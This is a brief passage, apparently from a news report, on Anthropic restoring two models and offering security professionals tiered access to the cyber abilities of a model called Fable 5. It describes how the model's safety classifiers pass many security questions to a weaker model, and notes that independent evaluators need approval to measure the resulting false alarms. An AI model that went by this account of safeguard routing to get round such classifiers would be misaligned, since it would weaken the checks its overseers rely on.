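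Anthropic later restored both models, and since October security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access to its strongest cyber abilities. An independent evaluator can now test Fable 5 without asking permission, but would still need Anthropic's approval to count the full model's false alarms, because Fable 5's classifiers pass many security questions to the weaker model.
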